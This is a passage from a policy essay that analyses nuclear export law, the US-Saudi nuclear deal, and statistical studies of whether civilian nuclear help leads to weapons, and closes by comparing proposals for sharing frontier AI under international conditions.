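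Another recurring proposal has been to guarantee countries a supply of fuel, on the theory that they would then have no need to make their own. Cleary thinks these schemes have failed to catch on because most countries can already buy fuel on the open market. A government that still wants its own fuel plant probably has some other reason, such as prestige, industrial ambition or the option of building a bomb.

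### The American export law

In 1954, section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act asked a partner country mainly for promises. Congress passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act in 1978, and section 123 now sets nine conditions, five of which would have made a clear difference at CIRUS.

| Condition in section 123 today | The gap at CIRUS |
|---|---|
| Supplied material and equipment stay under safeguards permanently | India kept the records and inspected itself |
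| A partner without recognized nuclear weapons accepts IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material | Inspectors could not enter the Indian-built separation plant |
| The partner needs American consent to enrich or reprocess supplied material, or material made with American help | Neither supplier had a say over reprocessing |
| The conditions also cover material and plants that result from the cooperation | The American heavy-water contract did not mention plutonium |
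| The United States can demand its exports back if the partner explodes a nuclear device or violates its safeguards agreement | The agreements did not define "peaceful" or say what would follow a breach |

The other four conditions bar any military use, require physical security, and give the United States a say over transfers to third countries and over any HEU or plutonium that results.

Consent to reprocessing is probably the most useful of these conditions, because a supplier can refuse while the plutonium is still inside intensely radioactive fuel. The right to demand exports back would be much harder to enforce, since the United States could hardly have drained the heavy water from CIRUS against India's wishes.

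The president can exempt an agreement from any of the conditions after finding that the condition would seriously harm American nonproliferation aims or otherwise endanger the country's defense. Congress must then vote to approve the exempted agreement. An agreement that meets all nine conditions takes effect after 90 days of congressional session unless Congress passes a resolution against it, which the president can veto.

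### Taking back the highly enriched fuel

In 1958 the United States decided to export fuel enriched to 90 per cent, which put bomb material into research reactors abroad. In 1978 it began a program to convert such reactors to fuel enriched below 20 per cent and bring the highly enriched uranium home. Engineers then had to fit enough uranium-235 into a core at the lower enrichment, the same problem that had led the Commission to allow the richer fuel.

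Fuel was the easiest of the 1950s and 1960s exports to take back. Once the highly enriched uranium left Vinča in 2002, no one in Belgrade could divert it to a weapon. Converting a reactor to low-enriched fuel is less final, because the reactor still needs fuel. Iran gave the Tehran reactor's need for fuel as its reason for enriching uranium to nearly 20 per cent.

### What suppliers could not take back

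Suppliers could not take back the chemistry of Purex, which had been in libraries since 1955, or the experience of the engineers they had trained. They also could not impose inspections on reactors already running without them. By the estimates given earlier, CIRUS made about 70 per cent of its plutonium after the 1974 test, while suppliers were tightening their rules.

The IAEA could at least look harder for secret work by people who already had the knowledge. The discovery of secret programs in Iraq and North Korea in the early 1990s showed how little inspectors could see under the treaty's ordinary safeguards. Inspectors had access only to places where a country had nuclear material, so they couldn't visit workshops that made centrifuge parts or laboratories still preparing to use nuclear material.

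The agency responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplementary agreement. It gives inspectors access to centrifuge workshops, uranium mines and research sites, some of it at short notice. They can also take environmental samples over a wide area and ask to visit places the government has not declared. A team that has learned reprocessing from published papers still needs a building to do it in, and the protocol makes inspectors more likely to find it.

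According to the Arms Control Association, 144 states have ratified a protocol, but the treaty does not require one. Iran applied its protocol under the 2015 nuclear deal and stopped in 2021.

### The exception for India

By the 2000s American law required a partner like India to put all its nuclear material under safeguards. India had never accepted this, and it had tested weapons again in 1998. But the administration of George W. Bush wanted a closer relationship with India and expected American companies to sell it reactors. Congress passed the Hyde Act in 2006 to make an agreement possible, and the deal became final in 2008, after the Nuclear Suppliers Group had also exempted India from its rules.

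In return, India accepted an Additional Protocol, though critics consider it a weak version, and agreed to close the CIRUS reactor. But it kept its weapons program outside inspection.

This arrangement may have helped that program indirectly, even if inspectors could confirm that every imported kilogram went to a power station. Suppose a country mines 500 tons of uranium a year and its power stations need 400, which leaves 100 tons for weapons. If it can import the 400, all 500 tons of its own uranium become available for weapons.

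The commercial benefit has not appeared. As of September 2026 no American company had sold India a reactor under the deal.

The rules did not hold up well in India's case. Suppliers had required countries to accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities in exchange for nuclear trade, then exempted India, whose 1974 test had done most to prompt the requirement. There was a case for the exemption, since India already had weapons and 34 years of exclusion had not changed its mind. But countries that had renounced weapons in order to get nuclear technology now saw India getting the technology and keeping its weapons.

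### Agreements since 2004

In 2004 Bush asked suppliers to stop selling enrichment and reprocessing technology to any country that did not already have it, and to require the Additional Protocol for all nuclear supply. Many governments supported some restriction but could not agree on its scope. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted a much narrower rule that requires the protocol only for enrichment and reprocessing exports. A country that has not yet brought a protocol into force can still qualify with "appropriate safeguards agreements in cooperation with the IAEA".

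The United States got stricter commitments from some of its own partners. In 2009 the United Arab Emirates accepted the protocol and gave up enrichment and reprocessing, terms that became known as the "gold standard". Taiwan later accepted nearly the same terms. According to Nephew and Bowen, every American agreement signed between 2009 and their article in September 2025 required the protocol, but only those two also ruled out enrichment and reprocessing.

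Other partners have had more freedom. Japan has advance American consent to reprocess used fuel from its power program. South Korea's agreement allows enrichment below 20 per cent if a joint commission approves. Washington long opposed such enrichment, but President Trump dropped the objection in November 2025. The two governments are now negotiating over a South Korean enrichment program that would not use American technology.

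The agreement that the United States and Saudi Arabia signed in July 2026 goes further than any of these. It does not require the Additional Protocol, and it could lead to an enrichment plant in Saudi Arabia that uses American technology. The two governments will first spend two years studying whether enrichment there makes commercial sense. If they then agree in writing, enrichment could begin at up to 5 per cent and, after another study, rise to 20 per cent. The text rules out sharing centrifuge designs. Two side letters remain secret.

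Saudi Arabia has no known weapons program and belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But its crown prince said in 2018 that if Iran developed a bomb, "we will follow suit as soon as possible." A 20 per cent limit on enrichment would offer little protection then, because enriching uranium to 20 per cent is most of the work of reaching weapons grade.

Saudi Arabia accepted a special safeguards agreement, which the IAEA would carry out, instead of the protocol. Inspectors could enter covered sites at 24 hours' notice and take samples. These extra rights apply only where American-Saudi work takes place, which brings back the old practice of attaching safeguards to the supplied item. Saudi Arabia's ordinary safeguards agreement still covers its declared material elsewhere. The special agreement seems to lack the right to ask for access to a site that the government has not declared, which is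 the most valuable part of the protocol when a country's leaders have talked about building a bomb.

The Emirates accepted higher standards than the Saudi deal requires, although the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) quotes Energy Secretary Chris Wright as saying that the deal upholds "the highest standards of nuclear safety and nonproliferation". As a senator, Marco Rubio, now secretary of state, co-wrote a bill that would have required any Saudi agreement to include the protocol and a ban on enrichment and reprocessing. A better argument for the deal is that Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, considers its inspection terms satisfactory.

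Vitro sold reprocessing designs to India in 1959, which the Arms Control Association overlooks when it says that the United States has never directly transferred enrichment or reprocessing technology to a country without nuclear weapons. *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026) makes the narrower, more defensible claim that no American cooperation agreement has ever supplied enrichment technology.

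Americans could build and run the plant themselves and keep Saudi staff away from the machines. This would protect the designs better than an ordinary sale, although some information could still leak through the joint study or Saudi regulators. Kissinger's objection to the Iranian plant also applies. The Saudi government could seize the plant, and Washington would then have to decide how much of the wider relationship to risk over it.

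Supporters argue that if the United States asks for too much, Saudi Arabia will buy elsewhere. A group of nonproliferation experts made this case to Congress in 2018. According to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *KSA Non-Proliferation* (2018), they thought American controls were stricter than those of other likely suppliers, so even a deal on imperfect terms would leave more barriers to a Saudi bomb than no deal. The argument is convincing for reactors, because Saudi Arabia has already sought bids from Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies, and the United States no longer dominates the market as it did in 1955. The two most recent American power reactors to start up cost more than twice the planned amount.

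The argument is much weaker for enrichment. Neither Russia nor China has supplied Saudi Arabia with enrichment technology, though both already cooperate with the Saudis on nuclear matters. Russia also has a commercial reason to hold back, since it prefers to sell fuel for the whole life of its reactors. The United States could probably have offered reactors on somewhat easier terms and still refused to help with enrichment.

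The deal may also weaken agreements elsewhere. The Emirates can ask to reopen their terms if another country in the region gets better ones. Iran has long refused restrictions that do not apply to others, and it can now cite Saudi Arabia's terms. Trump has ordered his administration to pursue at least 20 new cooperation agreements by January 2029, and future partners will presumably ask for the terms Saudi Arabia got.

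On 8 December 2026 the Senate voted 50 to 49 against taking up a resolution to block the agreement, according to Al-Monitor's *Senate rejects bid to block US-Saudi nuclear deal* (2026). Three Republicans voted with the Democrats. AsiaOne's *US Senate turns away effort to reject Trump's nuclear deal with Saudi* (2026) gives 14 December as the date the agreement is due to take effect, though the two governments must first exchange diplomatic notes. The agreement does not require Saudi Arabia to join the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab countries have recognized Israel, but Trump says he will go ahead only if it joins.

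## Did civilian help spread weapons? Studies since 2009

Since 2009, political scientists have systematically compared countries that received a lot of civilian nuclear help with similar countries that received little. Estimating how often that help determined whether a country built a bomb takes such comparisons, because histories of single countries cannot settle the question. The results look contradictory, partly because the researchers counted different things as help.

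In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), Nicholas Miller, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, sets out several reasons to expect a link between civilian nuclear programs and weapons programs. Trained engineers and plutonium-bearing fuel make a weapons program cheaper. A nuclear agency that wants a bigger budget may lobby for a bomb. A civilian program also gives a government an innocent explanation for buying enrichment or reprocessing equipment. Lower costs and lobbying should lead more countries to start weapons programs, while the innocent explanation should mainly help countries that have already started.

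Researchers therefore count pursuit and acquisition separately. "Pursuit" means a government takes serious steps toward a bomb, such as a cabinet-level decision or work on equipment that has no other use. "Acquisition" means it gets one.

### Does any help raise the risk, or only some kinds?

Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) gave the broadest warning. It compiled more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000, and found that countries receiving help were more likely both to start weapons programs and to finish them. The link was strongest for countries facing security threats, but it also held for help that suppliers usually considered harmless, such as training scientists or providing a research reactor. Fuhrmann concluded that no assistance is "proliferation-proof", and extended the argument in a book, *Atomic Assistance* (2012).

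According to the article, a country that already has trained people and a reactor needs less time and money to build a bomb, so a threat that would not have justified starting from nothing may be enough to justify a weapons program. India fits this well, since Bhabha had accumulated plutonium in a civilian program years before Gandhi approved a test.

But agreements differ in how much help they cover. One might cover an exchange of reports and another a 40-megawatt reactor, and some led to very little. A count of agreements may therefore reflect how much a government wanted nuclear technology as well as how much it got.

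In *Importing the Bomb*, Kroenig (2009) used a much narrower definition. He counted help as "sensitive" only if a supplier helped design or build a weapon, handed over a significant quantity of weapons-grade material, or helped build an enrichment or reprocessing plant. Reactors, training, uranium mining and fuel services did not count. By this definition, twelve countries received sensitive help between 1945 and 2000. Three of them (China, Israel and Pakistan), or 25 per cent, had nuclear weapons by 2000. Among countries that received no such help, six had acquired weapons, or roughly 4 per cent.

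Kroenig then used a hazard model to estimate a country's risk of acquiring its first weapon in a given year. After he allowed for wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances, type of government and trade, sensitive help still multiplied the risk by about eight. Industry mattered even more, since a country that made its own steel and could generate more than 5,000 megawatts of electricity had about 31 times the risk of a similar country below that threshold.

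These are large multiples of a very small risk, and the figure for sensitive help depends on three countries. Kroenig's result held when he dropped any one of China, Israel and Pakistan. When he dropped any two, the effect was no longer statistically significant, meaning chance could plausibly explain it. He points out, fairly, that dropping two leaves only one recipient that went on to build a bomb. But the eightfold risk still describes only a handful of unusual deals.

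Some of those deals were never civilian. France gave Israel a weapon design as well as a reprocessing plant, and China gave Pakistan a weapon design and highly enriched uranium. Governments that received help building bombs were naturally more likely to have them. Cases such as Japan, Taiwan and Brazil, which received help with reprocessing or enrichment from France or West Germany, are better evidence about civilian trade. None of the three has nuclear weapons, although Taiwan and Brazil both had programs that could have led to them.

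With only twelve recipients, how each country is coded also matters. India is not on Kroenig's list, although it bought its reprocessing designs from Vitro. Perhaps a private engineering contract did not meet his test of help from a supplier state. Including India would have strengthened his result. Egypt is on the list as a recipient of French reprocessing help from 1980, yet he also cites it as a country that failed because nobody would supply it.

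Kroenig reports the finding that conflicts most sharply with Fuhrmann's article in an endnote. He tested whether countries that had ever received foreign help building a research or power reactor were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. If anything, they were less likely to, and in some versions of the test the difference was statistically significant. He suggests that the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty may have worked, with countries giving up weapons in return for reactors.

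Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues discussed Fuhrmann's article with him in a published exchange, *Correspondence* (2010). The two original studies reached different results partly because Fuhrmann counted agreements and Kroenig counted help with actual construction. But both treated research reactors as a category of help and looked at weapons acquisition. Reactors could help some countries and restrain others, but their average effect on acquisition cannot be both positive and negative. At least one of the two results on reactors is probably too fragile to rely on.

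*Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Brown and Kaplow 2014) studied help from the IAEA itself, which earlier studies had not covered, as Gartzke and Kroenig (2014) point out. The agency inspects its members and also runs technical projects for them. The paper examined its projects since 1972 on the fuel cycle, which runs from uranium mining to the treatment of used fuel, and linked them to the pursuit of weapons. The agency was created to keep nuclear technology peaceful, but these projects may have slightly increased the risk that members would seek weapons. The help was more specialized than much of what Fuhrmann counted, though it fell well short of handing over an enrichment plant.

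### Power stations

A power station is the largest civilian nuclear project most countries undertake, and its used fuel contains a lot of plutonium, so one might expect power stations to have the strongest link with weapons. Miller studied countries with a power reactor running or under construction and left out research reactors.

He counted 28 countries that had such a program between 1945 and 2009 and never pursued a bomb. Seventeen countries pursued one after 1954, when the Soviet Union connected the first power reactor to a grid. Ten of them had a power program at some point while they were pursuing weapons, but the power program came first in only five: Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan. Only Argentina had a power reactor running when its weapons program began, and the political scientist Jacques Hymans has argued that Argentina never wanted a bomb.

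Miller then compared how often countries started weapons programs from 1954 to 2000. His unit was the country-year, so a country observed for ten years counts ten times. The last column below gives the number of new weapons programs that his percentages imply.

| Power reactors in the country | Country-years | Chance of starting a weapons program in a year | Implied starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one running | 592 | 0.17% | 1 |
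| None running | 5,606 | 0.25% | 14 |
| At least one running or under construction | 780 | 0.51% | 4 |
| None running or under construction | 5,418 | 0.20% | 11 |

(Miller measured the reactors a year before the outcome, which probably explains why the table implies four starts and not five.)

Power programs appear to lower the risk of proliferation slightly if one counts only running reactors, but to raise it if one includes reactors under construction. On the broader count, a country with a power program has an annual risk of 0.51 per cent, which adds up to about 14 per cent over thirty years, compared with 6 per cent for a country with no power program.

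But countries that build power stations also tend to be richer and more industrial, which makes a bomb easier to build whether or not they have reactors. Once Miller allowed for this, the odds of starting a weapons program were about 40 per cent higher with a power program, but the difference was far from statistically significant. Industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven. He ran nine versions of the test, using three measures of power programs and three sets of controls. The estimated effect of power programs was negative in seven versions and statistically indistinguishable from zero in all nine.

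The result depends on four starts, so one country can change it. Iran had begun building its Bushehr power station before it pursued weapons, but work there had stopped during the war with Iraq. In the simplest version of the test, a power program multiplied the odds by about 2.7, or by about 2.1 when Miller removed Iran.

The same example shows a weakness in the finding of no effect. Odds 2.7 times as high would matter a great deal to anyone deciding whether to sell a reactor, yet even that estimate was not statistically significant. Miller acknowledges that having so few cases limits what he can detect, but he replies that most of his estimates are small and negative, which one would not expect if power programs were a major cause of weapons programs. That seems right, but power programs could still modestly increase the risk.

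The figures on acquisition rest on even fewer cases. Of the nine countries that pursued weapons with a power program, four acquired them (France, India, Pakistan and South Africa). Of the eight that pursued them without one, three did (China, Israel and North Korea). North Korea is hard to classify because an international consortium briefly had power reactors under construction there. Counting it in the first group makes the comparison five of ten against two of seven. Miller reports that using other scholars' lists of weapons programs changes the balance again.

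Miller's results conflict less than they seem to with Fuhrmann's finding that agreements on nuclear power in particular raised the likelihood that a country would pursue nuclear weapons. Miller names 24 countries in Fuhrmann's data that signed such agreements but never began building a power reactor in the period covered. Five of them (Australia, Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Syria) pursued nuclear weapons by the coding Miller uses. Libya, for example, can therefore count as a recipient of help in Fuhrmann's study and as a country without a power program in Miller's. Because there were so few weapons programs in all, these five cases could account for much of the difference in results.

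### When wanting a bomb comes first

A harder problem for all these comparisons is that countries do not receive nuclear help at random. A government that already wants a bomb has more reason than most to ask for reactors and training.

An invented example shows how this can affect the figures. Suppose there are 100 countries, 20 of which privately want a bomb. Fifteen of those 20 ask for civilian help and get it, as do 20 of the other 80, but the help makes no difference to whether a country starts a weapons program. Among the countries that want a bomb, 40 per cent start programs. Among the others, 5 per cent later change their minds and start one.

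| Invented numbers | Programs among countries that want a bomb | Programs among the others | Programs among all countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received help | 6 of 15 | 1 of 20 | 7 of 35 (20%) |
| Received no help | 2 of 5 | 3 of 60 | 5 of 65 (8%) |

A researcher who saw only the last column would find weapons programs about two and a half times as common among recipients as among other countries, even though the help caused none of them. Countries that were going to start programs anyway were more likely to receive help.

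Cautious suppliers could create the opposite illusion, making help that has no effect appear to prevent weapons. If they helped only 5 of the 20 countries that want a bomb and 60 of the others, the same rates would produce weapons programs in 5 of the 65 recipients (8 per cent) and 7 of the 35 countries without help (20 per cent). This could partly explain Kroenig's negative result on reactors.

Real suppliers do not seem to have been that careful. In a separate study of the same agreements, *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (2009), Fuhrmann found that suppliers favored their allies and their enemies' enemies, and that democratic suppliers also favored other democracies. His dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy* (2008), had reported that norms against the spread of nuclear weapons had little effect on civilian nuclear trade.

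A country with a dangerous enemy has more reason to want a bomb, and suppliers have more reason to help it, so a habit of helping such countries would make the effect of help look larger than it is. Helping allies would make it look smaller when the supplier has nuclear weapons, since a protected country has less need for its own. It is not obvious which tendency is stronger.

The direction is clearer for sensitive help. Kroenig (2009), in *Exporting the Bomb*, found that strategy explained these transfers and a need for money did not. In a 2010 book with the same main title, Kroenig argues that suppliers are more likely to share such technology when it would constrain an enemy. China, for example, helped Pakistan after both had fought wars with India. Suppliers with this motive choose the countries with the strongest reasons to build a bomb.

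The usual remedy is to compare countries that resemble each other in everything the researcher can measure. If researchers could see which of the invented countries wanted a bomb, they could compare recipients with non-recipients within each column, and the false effect would disappear. Because nobody can observe a government's private wishes, researchers use crude signs such as a long-running rivalry or a history of military disputes. Kroenig's data, for example, record rivalry only as whether a country has at least one lasting rival, so Israel in 1959 is coded the same as a country with one lasting but minor rivalry.

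Kroenig runs two further tests. The first covers only the 18 countries that had a weapons program at some point, which removes most of those that never wanted a bomb. Sensitive help still multiplies the risk by more than four, down from eight. That drop is roughly what we would expect if some of the original effect came from the recipients' own determination. The second test pairs country-years with sensitive help with the most similar ones without it, and in that sample the multiple rises to about 13. Pairing makes the comparison fairer on wealth, rivalry and other measured factors, but it cannot correct for differences in motive that nobody has measured.

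Fuhrmann adds short histories of India and Pakistan to his statistics, a sensible way to check whether civilian help came before each country wanted a bomb. This check works better for India than for Pakistan, which relied most on stolen centrifuge designs.

Weapons programs may also lead to civilian ones, because a government wants cover or technology. France, North Korea, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan all started weapons programs before construction began on a power reactor. Miller records the reactors a year before the outcome so that such cases don't count as evidence that power programs lead to weapons. But governments can plan more than a year ahead. Sweden created its nuclear energy program in the late 1940s partly to lay the foundation for a bomb, long before it could have built one.

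Miller also considers whether suppliers kept power reactors away from the riskiest countries, as in the second version of the invented example. He finds attempts to do so in Libya and Iran, which both already had weapons programs. Only the attempt in Libya succeeded. He cannot rule out that countries choosing nuclear power were less interested in weapons for some reason he did not measure, and no one can test this by assigning reactors at random.

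### Suspicion and dependence

Power programs give a country plutonium and trained people, yet they do not clearly lead to more weapons. Miller argues that this is because they also make it politically harder to get a bomb. A country that buys power reactors attracts attention from foreign intelligence services and inspectors, and it has a valuable industry that other countries can damage with sanctions.

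To test whether attention leads to detection, he used 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of weapons programs in 15 countries. When a country had a power program, analysts underestimated its weapons program in about 15 per cent of assessments, overestimated it in 48 per cent and were correct in 37 per cent. When a country had no power program, they underestimated its weapons program in about 52 per cent, overestimated it in 15 per cent and were correct in 33 per cent. The lower rate of underestimates supports his argument less strongly than it would alone, because power reactors seem to have made analysts more suspicious without making them much more accurate.

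American suspicion can still restrain a government, because Washington acts on what its analysts believe. Among countries pursuing weapons, those with a nuclear power program faced American sanctions in 29 per cent of the years Miller studied, compared with 9 per cent for those without one. The declassified assessments are a biased sample, because the government chooses which to release and may prefer to keep its worst mistakes secret.

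Iraq shows how having no power program could help a country avoid suspicion. In 1983 the CIA found "no identifiable nuclear weapon program" there and judged that Iraq would need a large foreign reactor, preferably a power reactor, to have a weapons capability by the 1990s. Iraq was already working secretly on enrichment.

The other restraint Miller describes is dependence on foreign fuel. In 2017, 31 countries had working nuclear power programs, but only 12 made fuel rods for the light-water reactors that most of them used. A country that bought its fuel abroad could lose a large share of its electricity if suppliers cut it off.

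Sweden ran into this problem by pursuing nuclear power and a bomb through the same program. Its power reactors used American heavy water, and making plutonium for weapons in them would have violated the spirit of its agreement with Washington. By 1963 Swedish officials had also concluded that light-water reactors made more financial sense, but those needed enriched uranium from the United States, which came with inspections. The program had left Sweden dependent on the United States, which opposed a Swedish bomb. In Taiwan, most officials at a 1977 meeting favored accepting American demands, because they expected nuclear power to provide half the island's electricity and the United States controlled the fuel.

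Miller calls these easy cases for his argument, since both countries were friendly to the United States. France, India, Pakistan and South Africa built weapons despite having nuclear power programs. Washington never threatened France with sanctions. It waived sanctions on India and Pakistan when other interests mattered more, and South African leaders expected sanctions on their country to continue because of apartheid, whatever they did about the bomb. Dependence on a supplier restrains a government only if the government believes that the supplier will impose sanctions and will lift them once it complies.

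Research reactors and training involve much less of either restraint. They give a country useful experience, but losing a research reactor's fuel supply does not cut off a city's electricity. Miller gives roughly this explanation for why cooperation agreements and IAEA projects could raise the risk of weapons while power stations do not.

| Study | Help it counts | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
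| Fuhrmann | More than 2,000 civilian agreements, 1950–2000 | Pursuit and acquisition | Both more likely, especially under threat |
| Kroenig | Sensitive help to 12 countries, 1945–2000 | Acquisition | About eight times the risk |
| Brown and Kaplow | IAEA fuel-cycle projects since 1972 | Pursuit | More likely |
| Miller | Power reactors running or under construction, 1954–2000 | Pursuit and acquisition | No significant difference |

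These results are compatible, except for the conflicting findings on research reactors. A government's first trained engineers could tempt it to seek weapons, an enrichment plant could be decisive, and dependence on foreign fuel for its power stations could give it a reason not to seek them. But the exact figures don't deserve much weight. Miller notes that statistical studies had identified more than thirty supposedly significant predictors of proliferation, while his own data contain about fifteen new weapons programs. When researchers test so many explanations on so few events, some will appear to work by chance.

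The practical advice differs too. Fuhrmann wants suppliers to reconsider helping other countries build civilian programs. Miller wants the United States to sell more reactors, because it can more easily influence countries that buy from it. He also advises against demanding the "gold standard" that the Emirates accepted, since buyers can go to Russia. He would use quiet diplomacy and the threat of sanctions to stop enrichment and reprocessing from spreading. The American agreement with Saudi Arabia follows Miller's advice on selling reactors but goes against his advice on enrichment, because it opens the way to an enrichment plant.

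### Managing without a supplier

All of this assumes that foreign help was useful. R. Scott Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, doubts that a country needs it for enrichment. According to Miller's summary, Kemp shows that a country with fairly modest technical skills could build and run gas centrifuges by itself. It would need no reactor, and the plant would be almost undetectable to outsiders. Most countries that developed centrifuges on their own did so unnoticed.

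If Kemp is right, withholding civilian reactors does little to stop a patient government, and pressing it to forgo nuclear power may only remove a reason to monitor it. But Iraq is a difficult case for his argument. According to Kroenig, Iraq spent many billions of dollars between 1981 and 1991 and failed with centrifuges and several other enrichment methods before settling on magnetic separation. Pakistan succeeded with stolen designs and Chinese help. Some teams can evidently do the work alone, but a supplier can save them years of mistakes.

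Hymans explains such failures differently in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), arguing that many weapons programs stall because political leaders interfere with their scientists and engineers. On this view, Iraq's main problem was how its government ran large technical projects, and imported equipment could not have fixed that. If he is right, researchers also give foreign help too much credit when a well-run program succeeds.

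In a 2013 chapter, *Stop Helping Me*, Alexander Montgomery goes further and argues that assistance can slow a program. In earlier work he had stressed tacit knowledge, the practical skill that engineers gain only by doing the work. A team that receives finished equipment may skip the mistakes that would have taught it how the equipment behaves, and then be unable to fix it when it breaks. Libya is a plausible example, since it received enrichment technology and a weapon design from Pakistan's network but gave up its program without building a bomb.

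Kroenig responds that suppliers can send people along with the machines. Chinese technicians stayed in Pakistan until the enrichment plant they were helping with was fully working. So the value of help probably depends on how much of the supplier's experience comes with it. Training would then matter more than an export list suggests, which is consistent with the case of India, whose engineers learned on the Apsara and CIRUS reactors.

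Even countries without a supplier could draw on published work, such as Zippe's centrifuge reports and the papers on Purex. The statistical studies of foreign help do not measure the effect of such publications. They compare countries that received help with countries that did not, but the papers presented at Geneva in 1955 became available to nearly everyone at about the same time. If publication made bombs easier to build everywhere, it would have raised the risk for both groups, and comparing them would not show the effect.

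## Proposals to open AI in stages or share it under conditions

Nuclear suppliers could export reactors while holding back enrichment because these were separate technologies. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, also has parts that a company or government could share separately.

Developers share the least when they offer only access to a model. Users send requests to the model on the developer's computers, and the developer can monitor users and cut them off. Sharing the weights gives away much more. Weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions, that training adjusts and that determine how a model behaves. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run and alter the model without the developer's help. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model for free.

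A country can also share computing power, by shipping specialized chips abroad or letting foreign customers rent them remotely. Training methods are the knowledge of how to turn chips and data into a model, and skilled people take much of that knowledge with them when they move. These parts overlap somewhat, because a rival with access to a model can train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation.

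### What authors take from nuclear history

Many writers on AI policy draw on the nuclear precedent. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history or strategy to draw lessons for AI. Some study the early years of nuclear technology, and others cover international security, international institutions or domestic safety rules. Hatz found the works by searching academic databases and the web for nuclear terms, so the count doesn't measure what share of all AI policy writing makes the comparison. Some AI policy has a different basis, such as the European Union's AI Act, which draws on product-safety law.

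Critics object that AI is a general-purpose technology and easier to hide than a weapons program. Hatz replies that much of the literature comparing AI with nuclear technology does not depend on the two being alike. Some authors borrow concepts. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, adapt nuclear deterrence into a threat to sabotage a rival's AI infrastructure. Others look to nuclear history for warnings. Toby Ord points out that Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project. He expects that even an AI project with Los Alamos-level security would leak its key ideas, which would keep rivals close behind and leave little time for safety research.

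Nuclear history also makes ambitious plans easier to discuss. In 1946 governments seriously considered giving all dangerous nuclear work to an international authority, and Emery-Xu and colleagues have revived that idea for AI.

### An exclusive international project

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes a group of proposals in which one joint, safety-focused project would carry out certain kinds of advanced AI development. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a very strict version in 2023. Their consortium would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its member states would share the benefits. Sharing the benefits would not end the exclusive phase, because members would receive what the consortium made but would not be allowed to make it themselves.

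Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, prefers a partnership between companies and governments, led by the United States and limited at first to its allies. One reason is that if training runs come to cost tens of billions of dollars, only the richest companies and states could afford them. Belfield thinks a joint project would be safer and more legitimate than one run by a technology giant or a single country.

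Belfield's plan has five phases: agreeing on a pilot, running it, increasing the investment, absorbing the remaining projects and making agreements with adversaries. These phases add participants, but none returns frontier development to companies or countries outside the partnership.

In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) put more weight on access. One of their four model institutions, the Frontier AI Collaborative, would develop or acquire advanced AI and distribute it to societies that could not otherwise use it. They compare it partly to the IAEA's bank of reactor fuel and to the international authority proposed in 1946. It would not need a monopoly for this. But they warn that the Collaborative might have trouble distributing systems widely if they could also do harm, and that some recipients would lack the education and infrastructure to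 use them.

They also cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $1 million in four years. This is compatible with Belfield's expectation of rising costs because that expectation concerns the largest model anyone can build at a given time. It might therefore become easier for an exclusive project to stay ahead, but harder for it to keep any particular capability to itself. Its members would have to police smaller and smaller developers or eventually let others in.

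### Benefits in return for restraint

Other proposals offer countries something in return for accepting limits. The best known is probably O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024), which is modeled on Eisenhower's program. Belfield proposes an International AI Agency, backed by an agreement on chips. The most restrictive is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that works on the dangers of advanced AI.

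| Proposal | Open to | What members get | What they promise | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Keefe | Most states willing to comply | Chips and cloud computing; for poorer members also cheap access to models, technical help or cash | Safety rules at home, benefit-sharing and joint export controls | Experts from a central body, other members, and powerful members' own intelligence services |
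| Belfield | Countries whose national rules the agency certifies | Advanced chips, research and access programs | National rules for frontier AI that meet the agency's safeguards | The agency, eventually with data-center inspections |
| Scher and colleagues | All countries, led by the United States and China | Continued use of current AI, and assurance that rivals have stopped | No large training runs or research toward superintelligence | Inspectors at data centers, plus separate American and Chinese verification |

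Despite its name, Chips for Peace resembles the Non-Proliferation Treaty more than Eisenhower's original plan, which set no conditions for recipients. O'Keefe designed the three commitments to support one another. Sharing benefits would compensate countries for the cost of regulating AI, and export controls would stop outsiders from undercutting the members. The main leverage is the supply of chips, because the United States and its democratic allies contribute more than 90 per cent of the value of the semiconductor supply chain. A member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to frontier hardware and software.

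O'Keefe would test models for dangerous capabilities before release. Models without such capabilities would fall outside the agreement. Dangerous models might still be released with safeguards, or under tighter restrictions if safeguards were not enough. This part of the plan comes closest to a staged opening, although O'Keefe sets no date or test for ending the controls on chips.

Some benefits are also safer to offer than others. O'Keefe warns that a country might leave the agreement and keep the chips or model weights it had received, much as India kept CIRUS and its plutonium. Access to a model on computers the country doesn't control would be easier to withdraw. Poorer countries may want something more lasting, and O'Keefe thinks they should have a leading part in choosing the benefits.

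The plan assumes that private companies do most frontier development and that governments regulate them in good faith. O'Keefe acknowledges that governments might be more lenient with their own projects. An independent Chinese chip industry would also seriously weaken the plan unless China joined.

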